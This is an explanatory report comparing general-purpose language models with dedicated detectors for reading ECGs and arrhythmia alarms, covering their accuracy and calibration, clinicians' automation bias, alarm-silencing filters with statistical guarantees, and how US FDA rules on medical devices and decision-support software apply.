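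Queen of Hearts found significantly more of the blockages than any other reader. Its balanced accuracy was only slightly higher than the specialists' because it raised more false alarms, but missing a blockage is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. If one miss counts as five false alarms, Queen of Hearts made the equivalent of 9 false alarms and the specialists 41.

The comparison may favour Queen of Hearts, which was built to find blockages with or without a raised ST segment. The doctors had to say whether there was a blockage "causing a STEMI" (a heart attack with a raised ST segment), so a doctor who suspected a blockage without that sign might reasonably have answered no. The ECGs have also been online since 2013, so any of the three programs could have been trained on them.

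Two-thirds of these 36 patients had a blockage, far more than in most groups of patients with suspected heart attacks. Akar and colleagues cite a study in which 136 of 2,486 patients (5.5%) had a completely blocked artery. Among the 36 patients, 85% of Queen of Hearts' warnings were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 14% would be correct in a group where 5.5% of patients had a blockage.

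Specificity should be higher in ordinary patients, and could be much higher, because the 12 patients without a blockage had all looked ill enough for emergency angiography and many of their ECGs resembled a heart attack. The estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on only those 12 ECGs. The 95% confidence interval for Queen of Hearts runs from 35% to 90%.

### Were the models less sure when they were wrong?

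ChatGPT and Gemini also had to state their confidence in each answer. ChatGPT's confidence averaged 75.1% when it was right and 72.7% when it was wrong. Gemini's averaged 93.9% when right and 92.7% when wrong. Both gaps are statistically significant but too small to be useful. Gemini's median confidence in its wrong answers was 95%, so if doctors checked only the answers below that level, at least half of Gemini's errors would go unchecked.

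Akar and colleagues summarised the quality of these figures with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the model gives to a blockage, and o is 1 if there was a blockage and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If a model answers "yes" with 93% confidence, it scores (0.93 − 0)², or 0.86, when the patient has no blockage and (0.93 − 1)², or 0.005, when the patient has one. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

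Gemini scored 0.40, worse than answering 50% every time. A model that was always 93% confident and wrong 46% of the time would get the same score, and Gemini's results were close to that. ChatGPT scored 0.23. A program that ignored the ECGs and gave every patient a 67% chance of a blockage, the true share in this group, would have scored 0.22, better than either model. The models were not given that share, so the comparison slightly favors the program.

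ChatGPT's average confidence of about 75% was reasonably close to its accuracy of about two-thirds, so it was much better calibrated than Gemini. But its confidence hardly dropped when it was wrong, so the scores would give a doctor little help in deciding which answers to check. A chatbot generates its confidence percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, without the kind of statistical guarantee that Syed and Yasaei built into their alarm filter.

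Combining the confidence figures with repeat runs worked better. The researchers converted each answer to a probability, so that a "no" with 75% confidence became a 25% chance of a blockage, and averaged the five runs. ChatGPT's averages had an AUROC of 81%, compared with 62% for Gemini and 96% for Queen of Hearts. ChatGPT was therefore better at ranking patients by risk than its 11 misses suggest. A lower threshold for "yes" would find more blockages but also cause more false alarms, and researchers would have to choose that threshold on one group of patients and test it on another.

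### Doctors who see a wrong reading

Akar and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT might serve as a second reader to prevent unnecessary emergency procedures, because it raised fewer false alarms than the residents. Their figures show that this could be risky. If a hospital acted only when the residents and ChatGPT both answered "yes", it would avoid at least five of the residents' six false alarms, but it would miss between 11 and 20 of the 24 blockages, compared with 9 for the residents alone. The exact number depends on how many blockages both missed, which the study does not report.

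That calculation assumes that the residents would not change their answers after seeing ChatGPT's. But people tend to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which is called automation bias.

In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues tested how often doctors accept wrong diagnostic suggestions. Thirty junior doctors at a Czech hospital read the same 100 ECGs in three rounds, four weeks apart. In one round they had no help. In another, each ECG came with one suggested diagnosis, and half of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Doctors training in cardiology accepted 31% of the wrong suggestions and 90% of the right ones. For doctors training in other specialties, the figures were 42% and 88%.

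The cardiology trainees thus caught about seven in ten errors but also rejected one in ten correct suggestions. If they corrected every error they caught and misdiagnosed every ECG on which they rejected a correct suggestion, they would add more errors than they removed when the computer was wrong on fewer than 13% of ECGs. The real break-even point is uncertain, since a doctor who rejects a wrong suggestion may still get the diagnosis wrong.

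The doctors' confidence was not much of a safeguard either, because it correlated only weakly with whether they were right. Cardiology trainees were more confident than the others even when they made dangerous mistakes.

Both groups did better in the last round, when each ECG came with four suggestions, one of them correct. Novotny and colleagues think several options stop doctors from fixating on one. A language model could easily list four diagnoses, but the benefit might disappear if the right one was missing. The doctors had also seen the ECGs twice by then, so practice may have helped.

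Clinicians may find it harder to overrule a computer that is usually right. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The drop may be a different size for ECGs, but experience only partly protected these radiologists from wrong suggestions.

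A wrong automated reading can also affect treatment without changing how the doctor interprets the trace. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The Effect of Erroneous Computer Interpretation of ECGs on Resident Decision Making*, gave 105 residents a short case and an ECG. Some copies included a false computer report of acute ischaemia, meaning reduced blood flow to the heart muscle, and the rest had no report. The false report had no effect on the residents' interpretation of the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of the others. An experiment that recorded only the residents' diagnoses would have missed this effect. Its size is uncertain because the study used only one ECG.

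### What happens in ordinary practice

Doctors in Swedish primary care missed a larger share of the computer's false diagnoses than the quarter missed in Bogun and colleagues' study. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports that the computer was wrong for 89 of the 988 patients it labelled with AF or atrial flutter. Doctors left 36 of those errors (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received blood thinners they did not need.

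*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* examined 159,630 ECGs and found that doctors had changed about 30% of the computer's reports. Doctors with less than 15 years' experience changed 25%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 42%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28%. A high rate of changes doesn't prove good supervision, because these rates don't show how many of the changes were right or how many errors the doctors left uncorrected.

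The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. Clinicians face the same temptation when an ECG explanation takes seconds to read but minutes to check against the trace. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

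### Advice from a language model

Most trials of doctors working with language models have used written cases, so they offer only indirect evidence about ECGs. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from mid-2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, NEJM Clinician reported. Half of the doctors were offered unaltered advice, and the other half were offered advice in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

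The doctors who received flawed advice scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If it did no harm on the other three, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points. All the doctors had access to the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether those with flawed advice did worse than they would have done without it.

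Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 American doctors access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access must have missed much of the help it could have given. A supervising clinician who ignores the model's advice is protected from its errors but has little reason to use it.

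Wrong advice did less damage in two studies of pathologists, who examine tissue samples. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong AI advice in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to worsen the effect on performance. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI assistance improved overall accuracy, and pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in only 0.6% of observations. That is a percentage of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, so it does not show how often pathologists resisted a wrong suggestion.

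### Hiding the doubtful answers

A hospital could combine two of the safeguards by hiding AI answers that are likely to be wrong and leaving those decisions to the doctor. However, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors did not then decide as they would have without any AI, which could make this approach less effective.

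The researchers asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments for hospital patients with severe breathing problems. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and a patient could have several at once or none. An AI model, which was not a language model, gave a score for each cause. For one group of clinicians the researchers displayed every score. For the other, they replaced all the wrong scores, and a few right ones, with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The results for those doubtful scores were:

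| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores removed the extra false positives but none of the extra misses. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean the condition was absent, although all of them had confirmed in writing that it did not mean this. The visible scores may also have drawn attention away from the conditions whose scores were hidden.

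The researchers hid wrong scores more accurately than a real system could, because they already knew which ones were wrong. A system that relied on Gemini's stated confidence would have shown many wrong answers and hidden some right ones.

The extra misses came mainly from clinicians who had never used such a tool. Their miss rate rose by 13 percentage points, compared with 2 points for those who had. Training might help, but the experienced users were also more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effect of experience with the tool from that of being a physician.

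## Do detectors built for the task do better?

Dedicated detectors usually beat general-purpose models by a wide margin on the abnormalities they were built to find, and language models trained on ECGs have not matched them. A language model may be more useful alongside a detector than in place of one, but researchers have only begun to test using the two together.

### Heart attacks in 928 images

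*Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with ECG Buddy, a neural network that reads 12-lead ECGs from a photo or a computer screen. The study used 928 images from a heart hospital in Multan, Pakistan. Of these, 239 came from patients having a heart attack. The other 689 came from healthy people, patients with abnormal heartbeats and patients who had previously had a heart attack.

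The researchers cropped out any text, so the programs had only the trace. The language models chose one of five levels of certainty, and the researchers counted only "definite" as positive because that cut-off worked best.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC | Heart attacks missed (of 239) | False alarms (of 689) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 76.2% | 57.3% | 152 | 164 |
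| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1% | 6.2% | 51.6% | 7 | 646 |
| ECG Buddy | 96.7% | 97.1% | 98.9% | 8 | 20 |

Gemini detected one more heart attack than ECG Buddy, but only because it labeled almost every ECG a definite heart attack. Its positive predictive value was 26.4%, barely above the 25.8% of patients who were having a heart attack.

An emergency physician and a cardiologist also judged a sample of the language models' explanations. They rated 2 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations fully correct, and 12 of Gemini's 37. The researchers chose the sample so that about half the answers were wrong, which lowers both figures. But 20 of GPT-4o's 40 answers were right, and the model gave flawed explanations for at least 18 of those 20.

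At least one of the researchers is affiliated with ARPI, the company that makes ECG Buddy. The images have been public since 2021, so they could be in any of the three programs' training data. The researchers also chose the cut-offs using the test images. These problems might explain a few points of ECG Buddy's lead, but hardly a gap of more than 40 points in AUROC. Queen of Hearts, from a different company, also found more blocked arteries than ChatGPT or Gemini.

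In a group where 5% of patients were having a heart attack, ECG Buddy's PPV would fall from 92% to about 64%, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

### Two weeks of heartbeats

Patients with palpitations or fainting may wear a heart recorder for days or weeks. Technicians then go through the recording and pass the important parts to a doctor. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, tested whether software could replace the technicians. They used recordings from 14,606 patients, with an average length of 14 days. DeepRhythmAI, a set of neural networks, annotated the recordings, and so did a team of 167 technicians. Panels of cardiologists then reviewed a random sample of 5,235 events that the software or the technicians identified.

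The main results cover five arrhythmias that the researchers classed as critical:

| Arrhythmia | Sensitivity, software | Sensitivity, technicians | PPV, software | PPV, technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF, 30 seconds or more | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Fast rhythm from above the ventricles, 30 seconds or more | 97.3% | 62.9% | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| VT, 10 seconds or more | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
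| Pause, 3.5 seconds or more | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Third-degree heart block | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |
| All five | 98.6% | 80.3% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

A miss in this study means overlooking every episode of an arrhythmia in the whole recording. The software had 3.2 misses per 1,000 patients and the technicians had 44.3. The gap was larger for longer recordings, as one would expect if fatigue or the volume of data contributed to the technicians' misses.

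The software raised 12 false alarms per 1,000 days of recording, or about one for every 6 patients. The technicians raised 5, or about one for every 14 patients. Per 1,000 patients, the software avoided about 41 misses and added about 98 false alarms, or 2.4 false alarms for each miss avoided. The software is the better reader if a miss is more than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems a safe assumption when a false alarm only means that a doctor has to look at a short strip. The assumption is less safe for VT, because almost three in four of the software's VT warnings were wrong, and doctors could get used to dismissing them.

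The study may overstate both readers' sensitivities. The panels reviewed events that one or the other had identified, so an arrhythmia that both overlooked would probably not count as a miss. The authors' affiliations include Medicalgorithmics, the Polish company behind DeepRhythmAI, and the lead author, Linda Johnson, has received consulting fees from it, according to Lund University. Swedish research bodies funded the study.

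The study did not include a language model. A two-week recording from one lead, written out as numbers, would take about 1.2 billion tokens, so a general-purpose model would need a separate detector to choose which strips it should read.

### Scores that do not carry over to new patients

Published scores for dedicated detectors often come from data very similar to their training data. One well-known network, trained on 91,232 single-lead recordings, had an F1 score of 0.84 across 12 rhythms, compared with 0.78 for the average cardiologist. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* notes that this result comes from an internal test set and that independent testing on new patients remains limited.

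Elhussain and colleagues list limited external testing and unclear separation of training and test data among the most common flaws in the 108 studies they reviewed. Poor separation can greatly inflate a detector's measured performance. In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained an older kind of network to label single heartbeats. The network found 90% of early beats from above the ventricles when they divided the beats at random, so that one patient's beats could be in both the training and test sets, but only 9.7% when they kept each patient's beats in the same set.

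Some detectors also perform well on data from other sources. Elhussain and colleagues describe a network for ECG images, developed on 2.2 million ECGs, that had an AUROC of 99% on its own data and 97% on data from elsewhere.

### Checking an alarm against the pulse

Intensive care monitors often record more than the ECG. A catheter in an artery can measure blood pressure continuously, and a clip on the finger measures the pulse with light. If the ECG seems to show VT at 180 beats a minute while the other two signals show a steady pulse of 75, the patient is probably moving and the alarm is probably false. Real VT usually makes the pulse waves faster, weaker or more uneven.

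Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues trained a neural network to use this kind of evidence on the VT alarms in the VTaC dataset. The network receives whichever ECG, pressure and pulse signals are available from the last ten seconds before an alarm, and a record of which signals are missing. Its main task is to classify the alarm as true or false.

During training it has a second task, which is to reproduce the patient's blood pressure curve. The network estimates six quantities, including the heart rate and the resistance of the blood vessels, and a standard formula turns them into a pressure curve. The core of the formula is:

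C × dP/dt = Q − P/R

P is the pressure in the arteries, Q is the flow of blood from the heart, R is the resistance of the smaller vessels and C is how easily the arteries stretch. Pressure rises while the heart pumps blood in faster than it drains away, and falls otherwise. If the network mistakes electrical noise for heartbeats, the formula gives a pressure curve that does not fit the measured one, and the training penalises the mistake. After training, the filter no longer performs this second task and needs at most 4 milliseconds per alarm.

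The filter kept 95.8% of true alarms, and 74.2% of the alarms it kept were true. This means it silenced about 6 of the 137 true alarms in the test set of 482, and about 300 of the 345 false ones. It scored 85 under the PhysioNet formula, which counts each silenced true alarm five times, compared with 80 for the best earlier filter of this kind.

It is less clear that the formula caused the improvement. A version that reconstructed the pulse signals without any physics scored 84, and scores varied between training runs by more than the difference between the two versions. The network also barely learned to predict the pressure, as its error fell by only 2% to 3%. The researchers argue that the prediction task still helps by shaping what the network learns.

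Faulty extra signals can do more harm than missing ones. Removing the pulse signal lowered the score by 4.9 points, while replacing it with random noise lowered it by 6.4. For blood pressure, the drops were 1.3 and 5.0. A loose finger clip that still produces a signal may therefore be worse than no clip. Only about 36% of the recordings had a blood pressure signal.

### Sound, silence or defer

Any such filter will silence some real alarms. The system of Syed and Yasaei, which lets the user limit the share of silenced alarms that are real, works as follows:

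1. A neural network gives each alarm a probability of being real.
2. The system lets the alarm sound if the probability is above an upper threshold, silences it if the probability is below a lower threshold, and defers it for review if it falls between the two.
3. To set the lower threshold, the researchers try 59 candidates on 1,661 alarms with known labels. For each candidate they count the silenced alarms and the real ones among them, and calculate how high the true share of real alarms could plausibly be.
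4. A candidate passes if that upper bound is no more than 5%. The researchers use the passing candidate that silences the most false alarms.

The bound depends on the amount of data. If there were only one candidate and it silenced no real alarms in the sample, it would pass once it had silenced 59 alarms. If 5% of the alarms a filter silences were real, it would silence 59 in a row without including a real one less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). With 59 candidates, one could easily pass by luck, so each has to meet a standard 59 times as strict, which takes 138 silenced alarms. Syed and Yasaei also tried a grid of 885 candidates that took signal quality into account, where each would have needed 191. The larger grid produced a passing filter less often and did not produce a better one.

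They trained the network three times and tested each version on the same 482 alarms. The three versions silenced 265, 259 and 256 alarms, of which 2, 3 and 1 were real. On average, a version silenced 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the real ones.

The 1.5% leaves out real alarms that the system deferred. A deferred alarm waits for review without alerting anyone, so a nurse could learn of a real arrhythmia late even though the system never silenced the alarm. The researchers set the upper threshold so that at least 95% of real alarms in a separate sample would sound at once, but they do not guarantee that figure.

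### What the 95% guarantee assumes

The procedure for choosing the threshold has at least a 95% probability of picking one at which real alarms make up no more than the chosen share of silenced alarms. This guarantee holds if the labelled alarms are independent of one another and come from the same population as future alarms. A hospital with different monitors or patients would need to repeat the procedure on its own alarms.

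The alarms in the test data are not independent, because the 5,037 alarms come from 2,260 recordings. If a patient's unusual QRS complex causes the network to misclassify one alarm, it may cause the same error in all of that patient's alarms, so three of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

At 2.2 alarms per recording, 138 silenced alarms come from about 62 recordings. In the extreme case where alarms from the same recording were always alike, the sample would support a limit of about 11%, not 5%. The real effect should be smaller because alarms from one recording do differ.

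Syed and Yasaei checked for the problem by repeatedly drawing whole recordings at random and recalculating the share of real alarms. This did not change which thresholds passed. But the check is approximate, and it doesn't help when a sample contains no silenced real alarms, because every redraw then gives zero. The dataset also has no patient identifiers, so two recordings could come from the same person.

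Results were weaker when the researchers repeated the experiment 15 times with a slightly different network, dividing the whole dataset differently each time. A threshold passed in 14 of the 15 runs when they chose and checked it on the same alarms, but in only 6 when they checked it on separate alarms. When they used the same alarms for both, the system silenced an average of 57% of false alarms and 4.5% of real ones, so the figures of 74.8% and 1.5% look like a favourable case.

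A filter can also meet a limit set for all alarms together while doing badly on one group. Among silenced alarms with no usable blood pressure or pulse signal, 7.5% were real, compared with 2.9% when every type of signal was present. The filter still met the overall limit of 5% because the first group is small. A hospital could choose not to silence alarms that lack a pulse signal. This would only slightly reduce the number of alarms silenced, since they make up about 6% of the total.

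### Language models trained on ECGs

Liu and colleagues built PULSE from an open model with an image encoder, a projector and a seven-billion-parameter language model. They trained it on ECGInstruct, a collection of more than a million computer-drawn ECG images with realistic flaws, according to Khan and colleagues. GEM takes both the signal and the image, ECG-R1 can work with either, and OpenTSLM takes the signal without an image.

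PULSE did much better than GPT-4o on data from the sources PULSE was trained on, with a 27% higher AUROC on one test. On a harder set of questions from other sources, it scored only two points higher than the best commercial model.

In *anyECG-chat*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared PULSE with their own model, which reads signals. Their encoder cuts each lead into two-second pieces and represents a ten-second 12-lead ECG as 60 pieces plus one overall summary. The model first learned to write reports, then to state when an abnormality occurs, and finally to answer open questions and compare recordings. The researchers reduce every signal to 100 values a second. They also rescale each lead to run from −1 to 1, which removes the voltage scale doctors use to judge a raised ST segment.

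They describe six test sets as unseen. Four of these come from PTB-XL, the German collection, which supplied training data for PULSE and some of the training questions for anyECG-chat. The other two sets, CPSC and CSN, are from China and give a fairer picture. The figures are AUROCs:

| Model | CPSC | CSN |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 66% | 64% |
| anyECG-chat | 71% | 71% |
| ASTCL, a dedicated network trained on each set | 80% | 76% |
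| MERL, which matches an ECG to labels from a given list | 83% | 74% |

ASTCL beat both language models, but it had the advantage of being trained on the same collection used for the test. MERL beat them without that advantage. It was trained on ECGs paired with written reports, but it does not write text and needs the list of possible labels in advance. The scoring method may disadvantage PULSE and anyECG-chat because it measures how closely the wording of their reports resembles each label.

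### Language models with measuring tools

DeepArrhythmia, a system by Li, Fang and colleagues, uses separate programs to take measurements for its language model. A small network first finds the peak of each QRS complex in ten seconds of ECG. The language model, which has four billion parameters, then labels each beat as normal, an early beat from above the ventricles, an early beat from the ventricles, or a fusion of a normal and a ventricular beat. If the model's average confidence is below a threshold, the system uses one more tool to measure the timing and shape of every beat and another to describe the beats in words. The model then labels the beats again.

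In one example, the model first labelled all 13 beats normal. Its confidence was 98.9%, just under the threshold of 99.1%, so it called the tools. Their output showed that one beat came 0.66 seconds after the previous one, compared with a usual gap of about 0.8 seconds, and was followed by a gap of 0.99 seconds. The QRS complex was narrow. The model then relabelled that beat as an early beat from above the ventricles.

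The researchers compared the system with other models on a well-known American collection, keeping training and test patients separate. They gave every language model the detected peaks and the measurements in its prompt:

| Method | Beats labelled correctly | Average F1 over the four types |
|---|---|---|
| DeepArrhythmia | 95% | 0.59 |
| Support vector machine, an older statistical method | 93% | 0.52 |
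| Gemini 3.1 | 88% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.35 |
| PULSE | 65% | 0.21 |
| GEM | 46% | 0.21 |
| ECG-R1 | 45% | 0.20 |
| Always answering "normal" | about 88% | about 0.23 |

All three ECG-specialised models did worse than a program that always answers "normal". They were trained on 12-lead ECGs and whole reports, not on labelling a numbered list of beats, so these scores are weak evidence of how well they read an ordinary ECG. The scores suggest, however, that this training made them less adaptable than the general-purpose models. None of these comparisons included OpenTSLM.

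DeepArrhythmia was also less accurate on new data. The researchers trained a version on each of four collections and tested it on the other three. On average, these versions labelled 95% of beats correctly on the collection used for training and 70% on the others. A version trained on patients during surgery labelled only 9% of beats correctly on one of the other collections. The system takes three to four seconds to process a ten-second strip, and its makers intend it for reviewing recordings afterwards, not for live alarms.

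*CARDIOLOGENT* (Oh, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends treatment. It combines one ECG lead with the pulse signal from a finger clip. For each signal, a language model trained on that signal proposes a rhythm, and ordinary programs measure features such as heart rate and QRS width. Several copies of a general language model then exchange arguments about the reading, with one instructed to argue against the leading answer. The system receives the patient's age, illnesses and other details only after it has settled the rhythms for the whole recording. It then looks up guidelines, writes an assessment and checks that its citations support the assessment.

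On recordings from 65 surgical patients excluded from training, Cardiologent separated normal from abnormal strips with a balanced accuracy of 94%, compared with 83% for GPT-4o and 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was much weaker at naming the rhythm, with an average F1 of 0.45 across nine classes. Dangerous rhythms such as VT and heart block were among the rarest in the data. All the recordings came from one institution, so the study does not show how the system would perform elsewhere.

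### What a language model could add

The strongest argument for including a language model is that treatment depends on the patient as well as the rhythm. Oh, Rhee and colleagues point out that AF may need little treatment in a healthy 40-year-old but a blood thinner in an elderly woman with high blood pressure. A detector that reads only the trace cannot tell these cases apart.

Knowing the patient's history does not help if the model misreads the recording. One example is an 80-year-old man with high blood pressure, diabetes and frequent premature ventricular beats. GPT-4o recommended a blood thinner without mentioning the premature beats, and Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed AF that was not on the recording. The man's age and illnesses would have made either answer look sensible.

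Language models can also answer questions that a fixed list of labels does not cover, such as whether an ECG has changed since last year. anyECG-chat can compare up to six recordings, and another language model scored its answers 3.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.5 for PULSE. This is a real advance on a useful task, but the answers are not good enough for a patient to rely on.

A detector can't report a condition that is missing from its list. A language model has probably read about every condition in the textbooks, but this helps less than it might seem because the model still has to find the evidence on the trace. DeepArrhythmia's F1 for fusion beats, the rarest type, was 0.07. MERL's results suggest that matching ECGs to written labels, without a chatbot, is another way to cover new conditions.

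ECG Buddy and Queen of Hearts can also read a photo of an ECG when the digital recording is unavailable, so language models no longer have that advantage.

### Has anyone tested the division of labour?

Lee and colleagues recommend using language models to add context to the output of tools such as ECG Buddy, but they did not test the combination. Oh, Chung and colleagues tested part of it in their benchmark. When they supplied the correct findings, most general-purpose models chose the right diagnosis about nine times in ten. But those findings came from an answer key, and a real detector makes mistakes.

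The DeepArrhythmia experiments used real measurements of each beat. Without the tool that takes them, the system's average F1 on the American collection fell from 0.59 to 0.35, a much larger drop than from removing the image or the written description. The researchers also replaced the language model's decision step with an ordinary classifier that received much the same inputs. The best version of that classifier matched the full system's average F1 on the American collection but did worse on the other three, so the language model seems to have helped on most of the data.

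Measurements can also make detection worse. On the recordings from surgery, where the measured features were less informative, DeepArrhythmia did slightly worse when it always used the extra tools than when it never used them.

Three experts rated descriptions of individual beats for clinical usefulness without knowing which system had written them. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.7 out of 5 and DeepArrhythmia's describing tool averaged 4.2, even though DeepArrhythmia was far better than Gemini 3.1 at labelling the beats. These results fit the idea of using one program to label beats and another to explain them.

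Cardiologent comes closest to testing the whole arrangement. Two cardiologists scored assessments of 20 patients without knowing which system had produced each one. Cardiologent averaged 4.6 to 5.0 out of 8 on diagnosis, significance and management, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.3 to 4.2. With so few patients, the margins of error overlap. The comparison also can't show how much the division of labour contributed, because Cardiologent's specialist models had trained on recordings from the same institution and outperformed the general-purpose models even when used alone.

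None of these studies compared clinicians' decisions when they saw only a detector's result with their decisions when they also saw a language model's explanation. That comparison matters because a fluent explanation could make a false alarm harder to dismiss.

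## What does the law require of software that reads heart signals?

In the United States and the European Union, software sold to detect arrhythmias is a medical device, and its maker generally needs permission from a regulator or an approved outside assessor before selling it. A general-purpose chatbot that reads an ECG usually falls outside these rules, because its provider does not offer it for detecting arrhythmias. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device based on generative AI, which includes language models.

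### Intended use

US law defines a medical device largely by what its maker intends it to do. Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease is a device, whether it runs on a bedside monitor or in a web browser. The FDA infers this intent from the maker's claims in labels and advertising, and can also consider the product's design and how the company sells it. A disclaimer such as "not for medical use" therefore does little to keep an app advertised as an atrial fibrillation detector from being classed as a device.

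The intended use of an authorised device can be narrow. In August 2026 the FDA cleared Tempus ECG-PH, which looks for signs of high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. According to *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026), the software is for resting 12-lead ECGs recorded at a healthcare facility, from patients aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness and no known history of the condition. It is not for patients with a pacemaker rhythm or for repeated monitoring, and its only output is a yes or no. From these limits, a hospital can see which patients the maker's accuracy figures apply to. A chatbot accepts any trace from anyone, so no single accuracy figure could cover its use.

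### The exemption for decision support

Since December 2016, US law has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets four conditions, and the software has to meet all of them. They concern what the maker intends the software to do:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment that measures the body.
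2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The explanations are not legally binding, but the conditions are.

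Software that reads an ECG fails the first condition because the FDA counts the ECG waveform and the QRS complex as patterns. The agency also lists arrhythmia detection as a function that fails. Uploading a photo of the trace probably makes no difference, because the FDA treats any picture as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose.

Replacing the trace with measurements doesn't avoid the rule either. In one of the FDA's examples, software takes five consecutive intervals between heartbeats from a patient's record. The FDA considers it a device even if it only identifies a possible irregularity and recommends further tests. The same reasoning would cover a system like DeepArrhythmia, in which separate programs measure the beats for a language model.

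A clinician's note on the ECG report that the patient shows signs of AF is medical information under the second condition, and software that uses an AF diagnosis to give a doctor a ranked list of treatments can be exempt. The results of an authorised detector generally count as medical information too, if the hospital uses the detector as labelled. A company could therefore have a clinician or an authorised detector read the ECG and a language model suggest what to do next, and possibly avoid FDA review for the language model.

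This option is largely unavailable in an emergency. Software that combines ST segment changes from an ECG report with blood tests to identify possible heart attacks is still a device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and the doctor has little time to check it. The FDA's reason is that it expects automation bias to increase when users have no time to consider other information.

Software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options normally fails the third condition. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* quotes the researcher Bill Lotter, who expects little effect on traditional radiology AI because software that analyses images directly remains a device. Software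 that analyses ECGs also remains a device.

An FDA official said at a town hall in March 2026 that a language model can meet the fourth condition if it gives the professional enough information to review the basis for its advice (transcript, FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A fluent explanation may not be enough, because models often cite findings that are not on the trace. The risk is smaller when the model works from a short written report, because a doctor can quickly check the explanation against it.

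### What clearance shows

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and 21 CFR 870.1025 places arrhythmia detectors and alarms in class II, the middle one. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) describes them as devices that monitor an ECG and produce a visible or audible signal when an arrhythmia occurs, "such as premature contraction or ventricular fibrillation". The rule was still in place in July 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition. Detectors of premature beats and of ventricular fibrillation are therefore in the same class, although missing a premature beat is usually harmless and missing ventricular fibrillation can be fatal.

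Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.1025* lists 398 devices under the main code for arrhythmia detectors and 427 under the code for patient monitors that include an arrhythmia detector. Makers usually bring these devices to market through a 510(k) application, which the FDA's *Arrhythmia Detector and Alarm Class II Special Controls Guidance Document* covers. The maker must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use, is at least as safe and effective, and has no new technology that raises different questions of safety.

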